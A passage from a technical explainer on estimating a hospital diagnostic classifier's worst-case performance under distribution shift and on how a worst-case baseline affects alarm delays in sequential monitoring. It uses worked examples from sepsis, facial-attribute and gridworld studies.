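### Justifying the size

None of the formulas determines how large the set should be. If the set is too small, the real shift may lie outside it, and performance may be worse than the worst-case figure. If it is too large, the figure mostly reflects shifts that won't happen. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for robust training, which fits a model to do well in its worst case. The paper finds that a larger radius helps until the set covers the true shift, after which the harm from guarding against unnecessary cases keeps growing.

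The most direct justification for the size of a shift is past variation between sites or years. Subbaswamy and colleagues had data from two hospitals in the same network with similar patients. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at the first hospital and 23% at the second. With the share set to 0.39, the worst-case subpopulation had an ordering rate of 23%, the same as the second hospital's. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was also close to the worst-case estimate for that share. This is encouraging, but it is one pair of hospitals, and a third might have differed more.

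Another option is to set the share to the size of a real group, called a proxy group. In the warfarin data, Li and colleagues wanted good performance for patients of every race aged 50 or older. The smallest such group made up 5% of the data, so they set s at 5%. The figure covers every group of at least that size, including groups that nobody has named.

A proxy group is better suited to guaranteeing performance on small groups than to forecasting the overall patient mix. At any share of 20% or less, the worst-case subpopulation for the diagnostic classifier consists entirely of complex patients, and the worst-case risk is 30%. This is the right figure for judging the classifier's performance on its worst-served group, but using it as a baseline for monitoring the whole hospital means allowing for the possibility that routine patients stop coming altogether.

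A hospital that can't settle on a size can also work backwards from the highest loss it will accept. Li and colleagues calculate the smallest share at which the worst-case risk stays within that limit. If the diagnostic classifier's risk must not exceed 12%, complex cases can rise to 28%, which corresponds to a share of about 0.71. The hospital then only has to decide whether complex cases could realistically exceed 28%, which its staff can probably judge more easily than the right divergence radius.

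Some published rules set the radius so that the set around a sample probably contains the distribution the sample came from. Such a radius allows for sampling error, not distribution shift. It shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, but a larger validation sample doesn't make a neighbouring clinic less likely to change its referrals. The rules can also be very cautious. In the standard bound that Guo discusses, the radius for ten-dimensional data shrinks with the tenth root of the sample size, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data.

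### Calibrating the set on observed shifts

Recent work tries to set the size of the plausible set from measurements of earlier shifts rather than by judgement. Guo treats past environments, such as earlier tasks or sites, as a sample of what may come next, measures how far the true distribution in each one lay from the predicted distribution, and uses a high quantile of those distances as the set's radius. The guarantee holds if the past and future environments are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A hospital whose average patient age rises steadily would violate this condition.

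The method also needs many environments. With the usual small-sample correction, a 95% guarantee requires at least 19, and with exactly 19 the radius is the largest distance observed so far. Few hospitals have 19 comparable sites. In Guo's experiments, calibration was reliable in controlled settings but did not consistently lead to smaller radii or better decisions.

Other methods have weaker guarantees but need less data:

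- *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) multiplies an initial radius by a factor that it updates from past months only. The paper describes its radius on real data as an empirical tuning rule.
- *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) sets a weight for each input from the estimated chance that its value will stay within a given interval. Inputs that are likely to change can then move further than stable ones. The estimates rely on domain knowledge, although the method still performed well in tests with imprecise ones.
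- *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) builds the set from the covariate and concept shifts that an analyst expects in the task, instead of an abstract distance.

The largest body of evidence on real shifts comes from the social sciences. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies from two projects in which 65 sites repeated the same experiments. They separated the shift in participants' observed characteristics from the shift in how outcomes depended on those characteristics. Without outcome data from a new site, researchers can measure only the first shift there. When both were expressed in standard deviations, the first was usually larger, so it could serve as an upper limit for the second.

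Prediction intervals that used this limit covered the results at new sites about as often as they should, while intervals that assumed no hidden shift did not. Worst-case intervals also had valid coverage, but only when the researchers set the size of the worst case from the data, and they were much wider. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the shifts, which seemed to come from many small random differences between sites rather than from one change in the most harmful direction.

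The diagnostic classifier example shows the rule's limits. In event A, complex cases rise from 20% to 36%, a shift of 0.4 standard deviations. The errors that patient type doesn't explain have a standard deviation of 28 points, so the rule allows the hidden shift to raise the error rate by as much as 11 points above the 14% that the new mix implies. The resulting 25% is far above the 15% that the hospital obtained by assuming fixed error rates. In event B, the patient mix doesn't change. If the hospital tracks only patient type, the rule allows no hidden shift, and the fault falls outside the set.

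Jin and colleagues restrict their findings to settings like replication projects, where each site tries to follow the same protocol, and they name a change in recruitment as a case where the random model may fail. A broken data pipeline is even further from those settings. A later methods paper, *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026), considers purely random shifts plausible for one of the replication projects, but describes shifts in income data between US states as the hardest of its cases to model. For a hospital, past variation seems to be a reasonable guide to changes in the patient mix but a poor guide to data faults.

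### Conditions absent from the data

However carefully an organisation chooses the size, most of these sets contain only new mixtures of cases that it has already seen. The worst-case risk then comes from reweighting the validation data:

risk under Q = E_P[w · ℓ], where w = Q/P

The weight w makes some cases count more and others less. If the validation data include no children, no choice of w can show how the classifier performs on them. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of evaluating an intensive care model on data from an emergency department. Some events in intensive care never occur in an emergency department, so the data can't show how the model would handle them.

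The share rule, Kullback-Leibler sets and the log-odds method can't add cases that the original distribution lacks. Thams and colleagues prove that their shifted distributions cover exactly the same cases as the original one, and Xie and colleagues note that a Kullback-Leibler set around a sample can't include anything outside the sample. A larger radius only permits more extreme mixtures of the same cases.

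Transport sets can extend to new cases because they allow data points to move. An analyst can run the classifier on an invented child patient, but the correct diagnosis for that patient is unknown. The worst-case figure therefore depends on an assumption about how quickly errors can increase away from the known cases, and the validation data can't confirm that assumption.

A hospital could instead assume the worst about the missing group. If children might make up 5% of future patients and the classifier might misdiagnose all of them, the worst-case risk rises from 15% to

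0.95 × 15% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 19%.

This needs no data on children, but most of the increase probably reflects ignorance rather than real errors. A small labelled sample would reduce it. Xie and colleagues similarly use a separate labelled sample for each change they foresee, build a transport set around each sample, and take the union of these sets as the plausible set. For the hospital, a few hundred labelled cases from a children's clinic would improve the worst-case figure more than any refinement of the radius.

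## How worst-case performance is estimated for a fixed model

After choosing a plausible set, a hospital must estimate the highest risk in that set from a limited number of labelled patients. Calculating the highest risk for the diagnostic classifier took one line of arithmetic because there are only two types of patient, with known error rates. With dozens of attributes, hardly any two patients are alike, so the hospital must first estimate which kinds of patient the model does badly on. Most methods for doing this date from 2021 to 2024.

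### The worst case as a tail average

Let μ(Z) be the expected loss for patients with attributes Z. Under the share rule, the worst-case risk is the average of μ(Z) over the fraction s of the population where it is highest. Investors use the same quantity, under the name conditional value at risk, to describe a portfolio's average loss in its worst outcomes. Li and colleagues calculate it with a standard result from optimisation theory:

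worst-case risk = min over η of { η + E[(μ(Z) − η)₊] / s }

Here η is a trial cut-off, and (x)₊ equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise.

The formula works because every cut-off gives an upper limit on the risk. A shifted distribution Q in the plausible set can make no type of patient more than 1/s times as common as in the validation distribution P, so

E_Q[μ(Z)] ≤ η + E_Q[(μ(Z) − η)₊] ≤ η + E_P[(μ(Z) − η)₊] / s.

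The first step ignores patients whose expected loss is below the cut-off, and the second uses the 1/s limit. Both steps are exact when η is the expected loss at the edge of the worst fraction s and Q contains only the patients in that fraction. The lowest of these upper limits is therefore the worst-case risk.

The diagnostic classifier has an expected loss of 30% for complex patients and 5% for routine ones. With s = 0.5, a cut-off of 0% gives a limit of 20%, and a cut-off of 10% gives 18%. The minimum is at 5%:

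5% + 0.2 × (30% − 5%) / 0.5 = 15%.

The same cut-off gives 17.5% for s = 0.4 and 30% for s = 0.2.

If some variables have to keep their distribution, Subbaswamy and colleagues use a separate cut-off for each value of those variables. In the earlier example with a fixed age distribution and s = 0.5, the cut-off is 30% for patients over 75, most of whom are complex, and 5% for younger patients. The worst-case risks for the two groups are 30% and 7.5%, and weighting them by group size gives an overall worst-case risk of 13.1%.

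All of these figures depend on which attributes the hospital has recorded. Without a record of patient type or anything related to it, the expected loss would be 10% for everybody, and the formula would give 10% at every share. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) studies the same difficulty for treatments and social programmes. Nobody can observe the effect on an individual, so an analyst can't identify the 10% of people a programme harms most. Kallus instead derives bounds from the average effect among people with the same characteristics. Richer data capture more of the differences between people but make that average harder to estimate.

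### Estimating the tail from labelled patients

The hospital has a similar problem, because it can see whether a diagnosis was right or wrong but not the expected loss behind it. Ranking patients by their actual losses would put every misdiagnosed patient in the worst group and bring back the joint figure of 20%. Li and colleagues therefore work in two stages:

1. On one part of the validation data, they fit a second model, μ̂, that predicts the first model's loss from the attributes. Any regression method will do.
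2. On the remaining data, they rank patients by predicted loss and average the predictions over the worst fraction s.

The weakness of this estimate is that prediction methods tend to pull their results towards the average, especially for small groups. Suppose μ̂ predicts a loss of 20% for complex patients and 7.5% for routine ones. The overall average is still 10%, so nothing looks wrong. But with s = 0.5 the worst group is 40% complex, and its predicted risk is only

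0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 7.5% = 12.5%.

The correction compares predictions with outcomes inside the worst group:

corrected estimate = average predicted loss + average of (actual loss − predicted loss)

The error rate is 10 points above the prediction for complex patients and 2.5 points below it for routine patients. The correction is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2.5 = 2.5 points, which restores the true figure of 15%. Statisticians call an estimate with such a correction "debiased". The predicted losses cancel out, leaving essentially the observed error rate among the patients whom the first stage placed in the worst group. The predictions now affect the estimate only by determining which patients are in that group.

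Small mistakes in the choice do little harm, since patients near the cut-off have similar expected losses, but large ones still bias the estimate. Suppose μ̂ treats a quarter of the complex patients as routine, and the hospital sets s at 0.2. The group selected as worst then contains only three quarters of the complex patients, and other patients fill the remaining places. Its error rate is about 24%, against a true worst case of 30%, and the correction can't close the gap. Apart from sampling error, such mistakes can only underestimate the worst-case risk, because the selected patients are one of the subpopulations in the plausible set and can't have a higher risk than the worst one.

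To avoid wasting data, both research groups divide the patients into several parts, use each part in turn for the second stage, and average the results. Li and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate's error then shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as it would if the hospital knew μ exactly, so quadrupling the number of patients halves the error. This holds even if the first-stage predictions improve only with the cube root, so that halving their error takes eight times as many patients.

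For finite samples, they also derive an error limit that doesn't grow with the number of attributes. It depends on how well the first stage predicts losses on new cases, so a developer could define subpopulations by text or image features and use a large neural network to predict the losses. The limit is rather loose. One of its terms shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many cases.

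Their simulation confirms that the basic method works. They generated cases in which the true labels reverse for the 5% with the highest values of one input, a group on which an ordinary model does badly. With s = 0.3, the estimates approached the true worst-case loss as the sample grew from 1,000 to 256,000 cases. But the simulation appears to have used the estimate without the correction, so it doesn't show how much the correction helps in practice.

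### Why small shares need large samples

The variance of the estimate contains the factor 1/s² because each patient's contribution is divided by s. At s = 0.1, one extra misdiagnosis in the worst group adds ten times as much to the estimate as it would to the nominal risk.

The actual growth is usually slower than 1/s², because fewer patients contribute as the share shrinks. The table shows this for the diagnostic classifier, assuming the hospital knows each patient's type and counts the errors in each group.

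| Share s | Worst-case risk | Standard error with 1,000 patients | Patients needed for a standard error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nominal) | 10% | 0.9 points | 900 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 1.5 points | 2,300 |
| 0.4 | 17.5% | 1.8 points | 3,400 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 2.9 points | 8,300 |

The variance rises about ninefold as s falls from 1 to 0.25, while 1/s² rises sixteenfold. A hospital with 1,000 validation patients could report a worst-case risk of 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 31%.

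The first stage is also most likely to fail when the share is small. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that it may smooth over rare patients with high losses, which would make the estimated worst-case risk too low unless the dataset is large. A narrow confidence interval does not rule out this error, because it measures only the chance variation around the group the first stage found.

### The dispute over the cut-off

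Subbaswamy and colleagues published a corrected estimator of this kind in 2021. Where no variables have to stay fixed, it is

η̂ + average of { (μ̂ − η̂)₊ + [μ̂ ≥ η̂] · (ℓ − μ̂) } / s,

where ℓ is the actual loss and the square bracket equals 1 for patients at or above the cut-off and 0 for the rest. Li and colleagues use almost the same expression. The difference is that they choose the minimising cut-off on the evaluation data, while Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate η̂ beforehand, on the data used to fit μ̂.

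Li and colleagues argue that the 2021 estimator is not debiased. They say that treating the cut-off as a separate unknown requires correcting for errors in both η̂ and μ̂, and that the 2021 formula corrects only for errors in μ̂. They also object that the proof relies on a theorem about optimised quantities, although the formula contains no optimisation. Both sides build on *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020), which Namkoong co-wrote, and Li and colleagues say that the 2021 paper misapplied it.

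A short calculation suggests that the estimator is sounder than this criticism implies. Suppose η̂ is too high by a small amount d. The first term of the formula rises by d. The difference μ̂ − η̂ falls by d for the share s of patients above the cut-off, so after division by s the second term also falls by d. The two changes cancel, leaving a much smaller error, because the correct cut-off minimises the expression and small errors near a minimum have almost no effect on its value. The published proof may still be flawed, but the property it was meant to establish seems to hold.

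It holds only when expected losses are spread out around the cut-off. In the diagnostic example, 80% of patients share an expected loss of exactly 5%. With s = 0.5, a cut-off of 6% gives a risk of 15.6% and a cut-off of 4% gives 16%, so an error of one percentage point in either direction overstates the worst-case risk of 15%. Subbaswamy and colleagues break such ties by adding a little random noise to the predicted losses, at most 0.001 percentage points in their own study. This satisfies the theorem's condition, but an ordinary error in the cut-off would be far larger than the noise, so some overstatement could remain. Li and colleagues' theorem also requires losses to be spread out in this way.

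The 2020 paper lists two limitations of its estimator. The estimator isn't doubly robust, so an accurate fit of one component can't make up for a poor fit of the other. The estimate also isn't guaranteed to be monotonic in s, although the true quantity is. A hospital that plots estimated risk against s may therefore see the curve dip as the groups get smaller, and any such dip is an artefact of estimation.

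The criticism seems to have drawn no published reply, and worst-case curves remained in use. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, a collaboration with the FDA, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) applied them to a model that warns when hospital patients are deteriorating. The data covered 60,998 patient encounters at five Johns Hopkins hospitals, and the researchers ranked patients by expected loss given 91 characteristics. They measured performance by AUROC, which shows how well a model ranks patients who deteriorate above those who don't (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). AUROC fell from 0.986 for all patients to 0.919 for the 5% with the highest expected loss. The researchers estimated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the data.

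The tail-average formula doesn't apply directly to AUROC, because AUROC is not an average loss. The researchers selected the worst 5% by loss, so another group of the same size could have a lower AUROC. Some smaller groups did, such as the 562 patients with both anaemia and nonspecific lung disease, for whom it was 0.81.

### The sepsis test at two hospitals

A statistically sound estimate can still fail to match a model's performance at another hospital. Subbaswamy and colleagues tested this in 2021 with a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data covered 278,947 emergency-department visits over four years at Hospital A, and 2.1% of these patients had sepsis. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it used vital signs, laboratory tests and demographics. They held out 10,000 patients for evaluation.

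The plausible set held age, sex and sepsis status fixed and let only doctors' test orders change. As s fell, the worst-case subpopulation contained more tested patients, and the link between having sepsis and being tested weakened. The model would therefore do worse at a hospital that tests widely than at one that tests mainly patients with suspected sepsis.

Hospital B's ordering rate of 23%, about twice Hospital A's, corresponded to a share of 0.39. If the hospitals differed only in testing, accuracy at Hospital B should have been at least the worst-case estimate for that share. Accuracy there was lower than at Hospital A but close to the estimate, and well inside the estimate's 95% confidence interval.

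The close match is weaker evidence than it appears, because a worst-case estimate only has to be a lower limit on accuracy, and there is no particular reason for a real hospital to sit right at that limit. Sepsis was also more common at Hospital B, at 2.8%, which may have contributed. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would be 97.9% accurate at Hospital A and 97.2% at Hospital B, even with no change in testing. Accuracy is therefore a weak measure here, since a model could miss every case of sepsis and still score above 97%.

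The researchers also took s from Hospital B's actual ordering rate, so the comparison tests whether the estimate is right when the size of the shift is known. A hospital planning ahead has to guess the size, and if it guesses wrong, even an accurate method would give it a wrong estimate.

Testing the method on one pair of hospitals can show that it doesn't fail badly in a favourable case, but not how often the estimated limit holds. If accuracy fell below that limit at half of all comparable hospitals, a single test would still have an even chance of success. To show with 95% confidence that the limit holds at 95% of hospitals, researchers would need to test 59 randomly chosen hospitals without a failure.

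### Approximating the effect of a changed mechanism

The tail average applies to the share rule. For shifts in a named mechanism, such as a policy on testing, the analyst has to find the worst value of δ, the change in log-odds. One way to do this is importance sampling, which applies the earlier reweighting formula to each candidate shift. This works for small shifts, but for larger ones a few cases receive enormous weights and the estimate becomes erratic. Finding the worst shift is also hard when several mechanisms can change at once, because the estimated loss may have many peaks.

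Thams and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2022. They approximate the risk by a quadratic curve around the validation distribution:

R(δ) ≈ R(0) + g·δ + ½·h·δ²

The slope g measures how strongly the loss covaries with the event, such as a test order, among otherwise similar patients. The curvature h does the same for the event's squared deviation from its expected frequency. The analyst can estimate both covariances from validation data without reweighting. With several parameters, g becomes a list of slopes and h a matrix, and standard algorithms can find the quadratic's maximum over all shifts up to a given size.

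For the diagnostic classifier, the event is that a patient is complex. The slope is 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 4 points, and the curvature is 4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 2.4 points. A rise in complex cases to 40% corresponds to δ = 0.98, so the approximate risk is

10% + 4% × 0.98 + ½ × 2.4% × 0.98² ≈ 15.1%.

The true figure is 15%. At δ = 3, the approximation gives about 33%, but the true risk is 26% and no mix of the two groups could have a risk above 30%. Thams and colleagues prove that this error is within a limit that depends on the square of the shift's size and on how much the covariances change as the shift grows to that size. In their simulated example of laboratory testing, the approximation was accurate for small shifts and found the correct worst case within the permitted range. It also showed that a fall in testing did more harm than an equal rise.

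Their main experiment used artificial faces so that they could check each estimate against the truth. An image generator trained on photographs of celebrities produced faces with chosen attributes, such as baldness or lipstick, and a neural network classified each face as male or female. The researchers say they don't endorse this task and chose it because studies of bias often use it. The shifts could change how common each attribute was among people of a given age and sex, through 31 parameters with a combined size of at most 2. They drew 100 validation sets, used both methods to look for the worst shift in each, and then generated new faces under the shifts they found.

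| Average over 100 validation sets | Quadratic approximation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the shift | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Estimated accuracy under the shift found | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| Actual accuracy under the shift found | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| Time per search | 0.01 seconds | 2.14 seconds |

The quadratic approximation found a more harmful shift than importance sampling did in 96% of the runs. Its estimates were about 1 point too pessimistic, compared with almost 7 points for importance sampling. When the researchers used importance sampling only to evaluate the shift that the approximation had found, it gave the same average estimate of 86.3%, so its problem lay in the search. Thams and colleagues suggest that the search overfits by picking, from many noisy estimates, a shift whose estimated loss happens to be too high. Any method that maximises a noisy estimate runs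 this risk. An analyst could reduce it by searching on one half of the data and evaluating the chosen shift on the other.

In a typical shift from the experiment, the share of older women who were bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the share of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. These and similar changes lowered accuracy by about 4 points, which shows that the classifier relied on such associations. Accuracy was higher under all 400 random shifts of the same size, although 400 attempts cover very little of a space with 31 dimensions. The 87.4% figure is therefore the accuracy under the worst shift that either method found, and a worse one may exist within the same limits. When Thams and colleagues allowed shifts four times as large, the average drop was 23%.

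The experiment is good evidence for the search method but weaker evidence about deployed models, because the generator produced images in the same way before and after each shift, and only the frequency of attributes changed. A new camera or different lighting would change the images themselves, and Thams and colleagues note that their method doesn't readily extend to such changes.

### Evidence from more hospitals

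Research from 2026 covers more hospitals, but none of it seems to test a worst-case estimate directly. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) takes a model trained at one hospital in eICU, a database of intensive care stays, and estimates its error at three others. The estimates varied substantially between hospitals for low blood oxygen and for BNP, a marker of heart failure, but less for two other blood tests. They cover only hospitals whose patient data are already available, so they can't replace a worst-case figure for a hospital that nobody has data on yet.

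Doctors order a test only for some patients, so only those patients have a true label. In the study, adjusting for this selection, in addition to differences in the patients' characteristics, noticeably changed some of the estimates. Selective testing can also affect worst-case estimates, because if patients in the worst subpopulation are rarely tested, the hospital has few labels for the group that determines its worst-case risk.

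*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) uses each of several hospitals in turn as the outside test site. For most of them, the usual comparison showed worse performance than at the development hospitals. The study then separated the outside patients who resembled the development patients from those who did not, which helps to distinguish a model that is unreliable from one that is being applied to unfamiliar patients. Researchers could test worst-case estimates with the same rotation by calculating the estimate without one hospital's data, checking whether the model's risk at that hospital exceeds it, and repeating this for every hospital.

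## What happens when the worst case becomes the alarm line

Suppose the hospital accepts 15% as the classifier's worst-case risk and makes it the alarm line, with no further tolerance. Raising the line from 12% to 15% widens the margin slightly and also changes what an alarm means. The nominal test starts from a single distribution, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the conditions in which the model performs satisfactorily. With a worst-case line, the hospital treats every distribution in the plausible set as satisfactory, including conditions it has never experienced.

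### Testing against a set

The test now decides between two different hypotheses:

H₀: the cases come from a distribution in the plausible set

H₁: the cases come from a distribution outside the set

A monitor should raise an alarm only if no distribution in the set explains the data, so any distribution that does explain it prevents an alarm, even if it isn't the true one. For example, if the classifier misdiagnoses 14% of recent patients, a case mix with 36% complex patients would explain that error rate. A monitor that only counts errors then has no grounds for an alarm, whether or not complex cases have actually increased.

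Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* that a model learned from limited data almost certainly differs a little from reality. An operator therefore learns nothing new from an alarm that the two are not identical, which is a good reason to test a set of distributions instead of a single one. The same applies to the hospital, whose share of complex cases will never be exactly 20%. A nominal monitor allows for such differences with a tolerance, while a set-based monitor defines which deviations are acceptable.

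The limit on false alarms must now hold for every distribution in the set. For a monitor that only counts errors, the set reduces to a range of error rates, from 5% with no complex patients to 15% when they make up 40% of patients. The bets made by the gambler from the nominal test must not be profitable at any error rate in this range. Bets that pay out on errors are most profitable when errors are most common, so checking them at 15% is enough.

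The betting bound in the nominal test assumed a constant risk. With this approach, the limit on false alarms holds even if the error rate varies within the range from day to day, in any pattern, because each bet is fair at every permitted rate.

### The least favourable distribution

The distribution with a 15% error rate is the least favourable one in the set, meaning that it is the hardest to tell apart from a fault of all the conditions the hospital accepts. The term "least favourable" comes from robust hypothesis testing, and researchers later applied it to minimax change detection, where the goal is to find the test with the shortest worst-case delay. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn, 2009) assumes one set of possible distributions before the change and another after it. Loosely speaking, the least favourable distribution in each set is the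 one nearest to the other set.

Suppose the hospital wants to detect any error rate of 18% or more. The fault in event B would produce an error rate of 18% if complex cases had also risen to 40%:

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%.

The least favourable pair is then 15% before the change and 18% after it. Unnikrishnan and colleagues prove that a test built for this pair alone has the shortest worst-case delay of all tests that keep false alarms rare across all the accepted distributions. Their proof requires that the apparent evidence of a fault tend to be strongest under the least favourable of the accepted distributions and weakest under the least favourable of the faulty ones. The classifier meets this condition because more errors give stronger evidence of a fault, and 15% is the highest accepted error rate and 18% the lowest faulty one.

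The test is a running score called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Every error adds ln(0.18/0.15) = 0.182 to the score, and every correct diagnosis subtracts 0.036. If the score falls below zero, it restarts from zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. At an error rate of 18%, the score rises by about 0.003 per patient on average. At 15%, it tends to fall by about the same amount, and at 14%, the rate in events A and B, it tends to fall by about 0.005.

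A test built for the least favourable pair is slower than necessary for larger changes. In one simulation, Unnikrishnan and colleagues raised the mean of a normal distribution from 0 to between 0.1 and 3, and allowed one false alarm per 1,000 observations on average. They built the robust test for the smallest rise. The table shows the worst-case delay, measured in observations.

| Rise in the mean | Test that knows the size of the rise | Robust test | Test that estimates the rise from the data |
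|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 242.7 | 242.7 | 496 |
| 0.4 | 43.2 | 55.6 | 57.2 |
| 1.0 | 10.5 | 21.5 | 12.35 |

The robust test did best where detection was hardest, but took twice as long as the ideal test to detect a rise of 1.0. In this simulation, only the distribution after the change was uncertain.

A second simulation is closer to the hospital's problem because the distribution before the change was uncertain too. Each distribution was a mixture of a normal distribution and an arbitrary contamination. With 0.5% contamination, the robust test needed 11.3 observations, 9% more than the ideal test. With 5% contamination, which makes the sets of possible distributions larger, it needed 15.1, or 66% more.

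Unnikrishnan and colleagues also derive an upper limit on this added delay. If the classifier's risk rises from 10% to 18%, a test built for 15% and 18% can take up to about nine times as long as one built for the true figures. Some of that difference is deliberate, because the hospital has decided to accept event A and the faster test would also raise an alarm then.

The same method works for sets based on transport distances. Xie (2022), in *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, builds one set around 50 samples of normal data and another around 50 samples of changed data. The least favourable pair consists of the two distributions, one from each set, with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. Xie notes that a larger radius makes the test more robust but lengthens the detection delay. The radii must also be small enough that the sets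 don't overlap, because a distribution in both sets couldn't be classified as normal or changed. Xie therefore had to choose smaller radii for small changes.

A monitoring method can allow for uncertainty about faults without making its definition of normal conditions more lenient. In the transport-set method that Xie and colleagues published in 2023, the distribution before the change is known, and only the distribution after it is uncertain. A larger uncertainty set includes milder faults, which slows the test, but unlike the hospital's 15% line, it does not reclassify any fault as normal.

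### A betting monitor for a range of models

Kurečka and colleagues use tests against a set to monitor autonomous agents. Engineers can prove that an agent will behave safely in a model of its environment, but the proof does not apply if the real environment differs from the model. A robust model allows for some uncertainty by giving each transition a range of probabilities. The monitor should raise an alarm if the environment's transition probabilities fall outside these ranges.

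Their running example is a gridworld, a simplified environment in which an agent moves between cells, here arranged in a single row. The agent chooses to move left or right. In the robust model, each move succeeds with probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise the agent slips the other way. The real environment also has a wind blowing to the right, which the model leaves out, so moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95.

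The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes all of it on each move. One possible bet multiplies the wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure. Its expected payoff is highest at the top of the permitted range:

0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995.

Since this is below 1, the bet is fair for every probability that the model allows. If the model is right, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's inequality, so the monitor can raise an alarm at 20 with δ = 0.05.

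In the windy environment, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.95 × ln 1.1 + 0.05 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045

per step. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 67 steps if the agent always moves right.

The expected growth of log wealth is a better guide to a bet than its expected payoff. For example, another fair bet pays 1/0.85, or about 1.18, after a success and nothing after a failure. Its expected payoff in the wind is 1.12, compared with about 1.07 for the first bet. But the first failure reduces the monitor's wealth to zero, and it can never recover.

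The width of the range strongly affects the delay. Against the range of 0.65 to 0.85, the best possible bet would need about 59 steps, compared with about 21 if the model had specified a success rate of exactly 0.75. If the range had extended to 0.95, no fair bet would have grown. A different type of monitor would not help, because Kurečka and colleagues prove that, for models of this kind, every monitor with the same false-alarm guarantee has a betting counterpart that raises the alarm no later.

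Their evaluation covered 925 cases in 18 Markov chains (random processes that move between states) and five gridworlds. In most cases, the monitor checked a true environment against an incorrect model. Each case had 300 runs of 10,000 steps, with δ set to 5%. No alarm was warranted in 148 cases, either because the model was correct (90 cases) or because the permitted ranges still contained the true environment (58 cases). The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in all 148.

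The results on detection were more mixed:

| Monitor | Evidence it uses | Mismatched runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| New betting monitor | Patterns shared across similar transitions | 5.0% |
| Score-based monitor | How well the model predicted each outcome | 15.8% |
| Transition-wise monitor | A separate estimate for each transition | 21.5% |

These percentages count only the 210,221 runs in which an ideal monitor, with full knowledge of the environment, raised an alarm. By subtraction, even the ideal monitor raised no alarm within 10,000 steps in about 23,000 other runs, roughly a tenth of all runs with a mismatch. The table therefore probably understates the overall share of undetected mismatches.

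A monitor can also miss a large mismatch if it pools the evidence. In the windy gridworld, moves to the left succeed with probability 0.55 and moves to the right with probability 0.95. If the agent moves left and right equally often, the overall success rate is (0.95 + 0.55)/2 = 0.75, as the model predicts. Kurečka and colleagues show that score-based bets can't detect the wind in this situation, although both success rates lie outside the permitted range. When they gave the new monitor the agent's coordinates, it detected nearly twice as many of the gridworld mismatches.

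The classifier's overall error rate pools evidence in the same way. Suppose a fault raised the error rate on routine patients from 5% to 7.5% while the share of complex cases happened to fall from 20% to 11%. The overall rate would stay at about 10%, so neither a nominal nor a worst-case line would trigger an alarm.

### What the higher line costs in delay

The gridworld calculation also works for the hospital. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove a lower limit on the average number of cases that any valid test needs:

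average number of cases ≥ ln(1/δ) / D

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the nearest distribution in the accepted set. Adding distributions to the set either reduces D or leaves it unchanged, so this limit either rises or stays the same.

For a true error rate q and an alarm line p, the divergence is

D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With a true error rate of 18%, D is 0.0151 for the nominal line of 12% and 0.00335 for the worst-case line of 15%. At δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, so detection takes about 200 labelled cases against the 12% line and about 890 against the 15% line. The higher line halves the distance to the true error rate, from 6 points to 3, but the delay more than quadruples because the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the distance. If the hospital also added its tolerance of 2 points to the worst-case baseline,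 the line would rise to 17% and the delay to about 8,600 cases.

The same formula gives the following delays for other error rates. The 20% line corresponds to a plausible set with s = 0.5 on inputs and labels jointly.

| True error rate | 12% line | 15% line | 20% line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1,650 | no alarm due | no alarm due |
| 18% | 200 | 890 | no alarm due |
| 20% | 120 | 330 | no alarm due |
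| 30% | 26 | 42 | 110 |

The choice of line matters most for moderate faults. A hospital would probably notice an error rate of 30% quickly with either of the two lower lines. At 18%, where the fault from event B coincides with a heavy case mix, the higher of the two needs 690 more labelled cases to raise an alarm. The fault adds 3 points to the error rate, so it causes about 20 more wrong diagnoses in that time. If only one patient in ten gets a confirmed diagnosis, collecting those 690 cases takes 6,900 patients, and the fault causes about 200 more wrong diagnoses.

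These delays rest on several approximations, most of which make them too short:

- The formula gives a lower limit. A test can come close to it when δ is very small, but a real monitor has to learn the new error rate as it goes. Agrawal and colleagues also show that the number of cases needed grows faster than 1/D for some error rates that lie very close to the line.
- The cases are independent and the error rate is constant. Agrawal and colleagues name independence as a limitation of their results.
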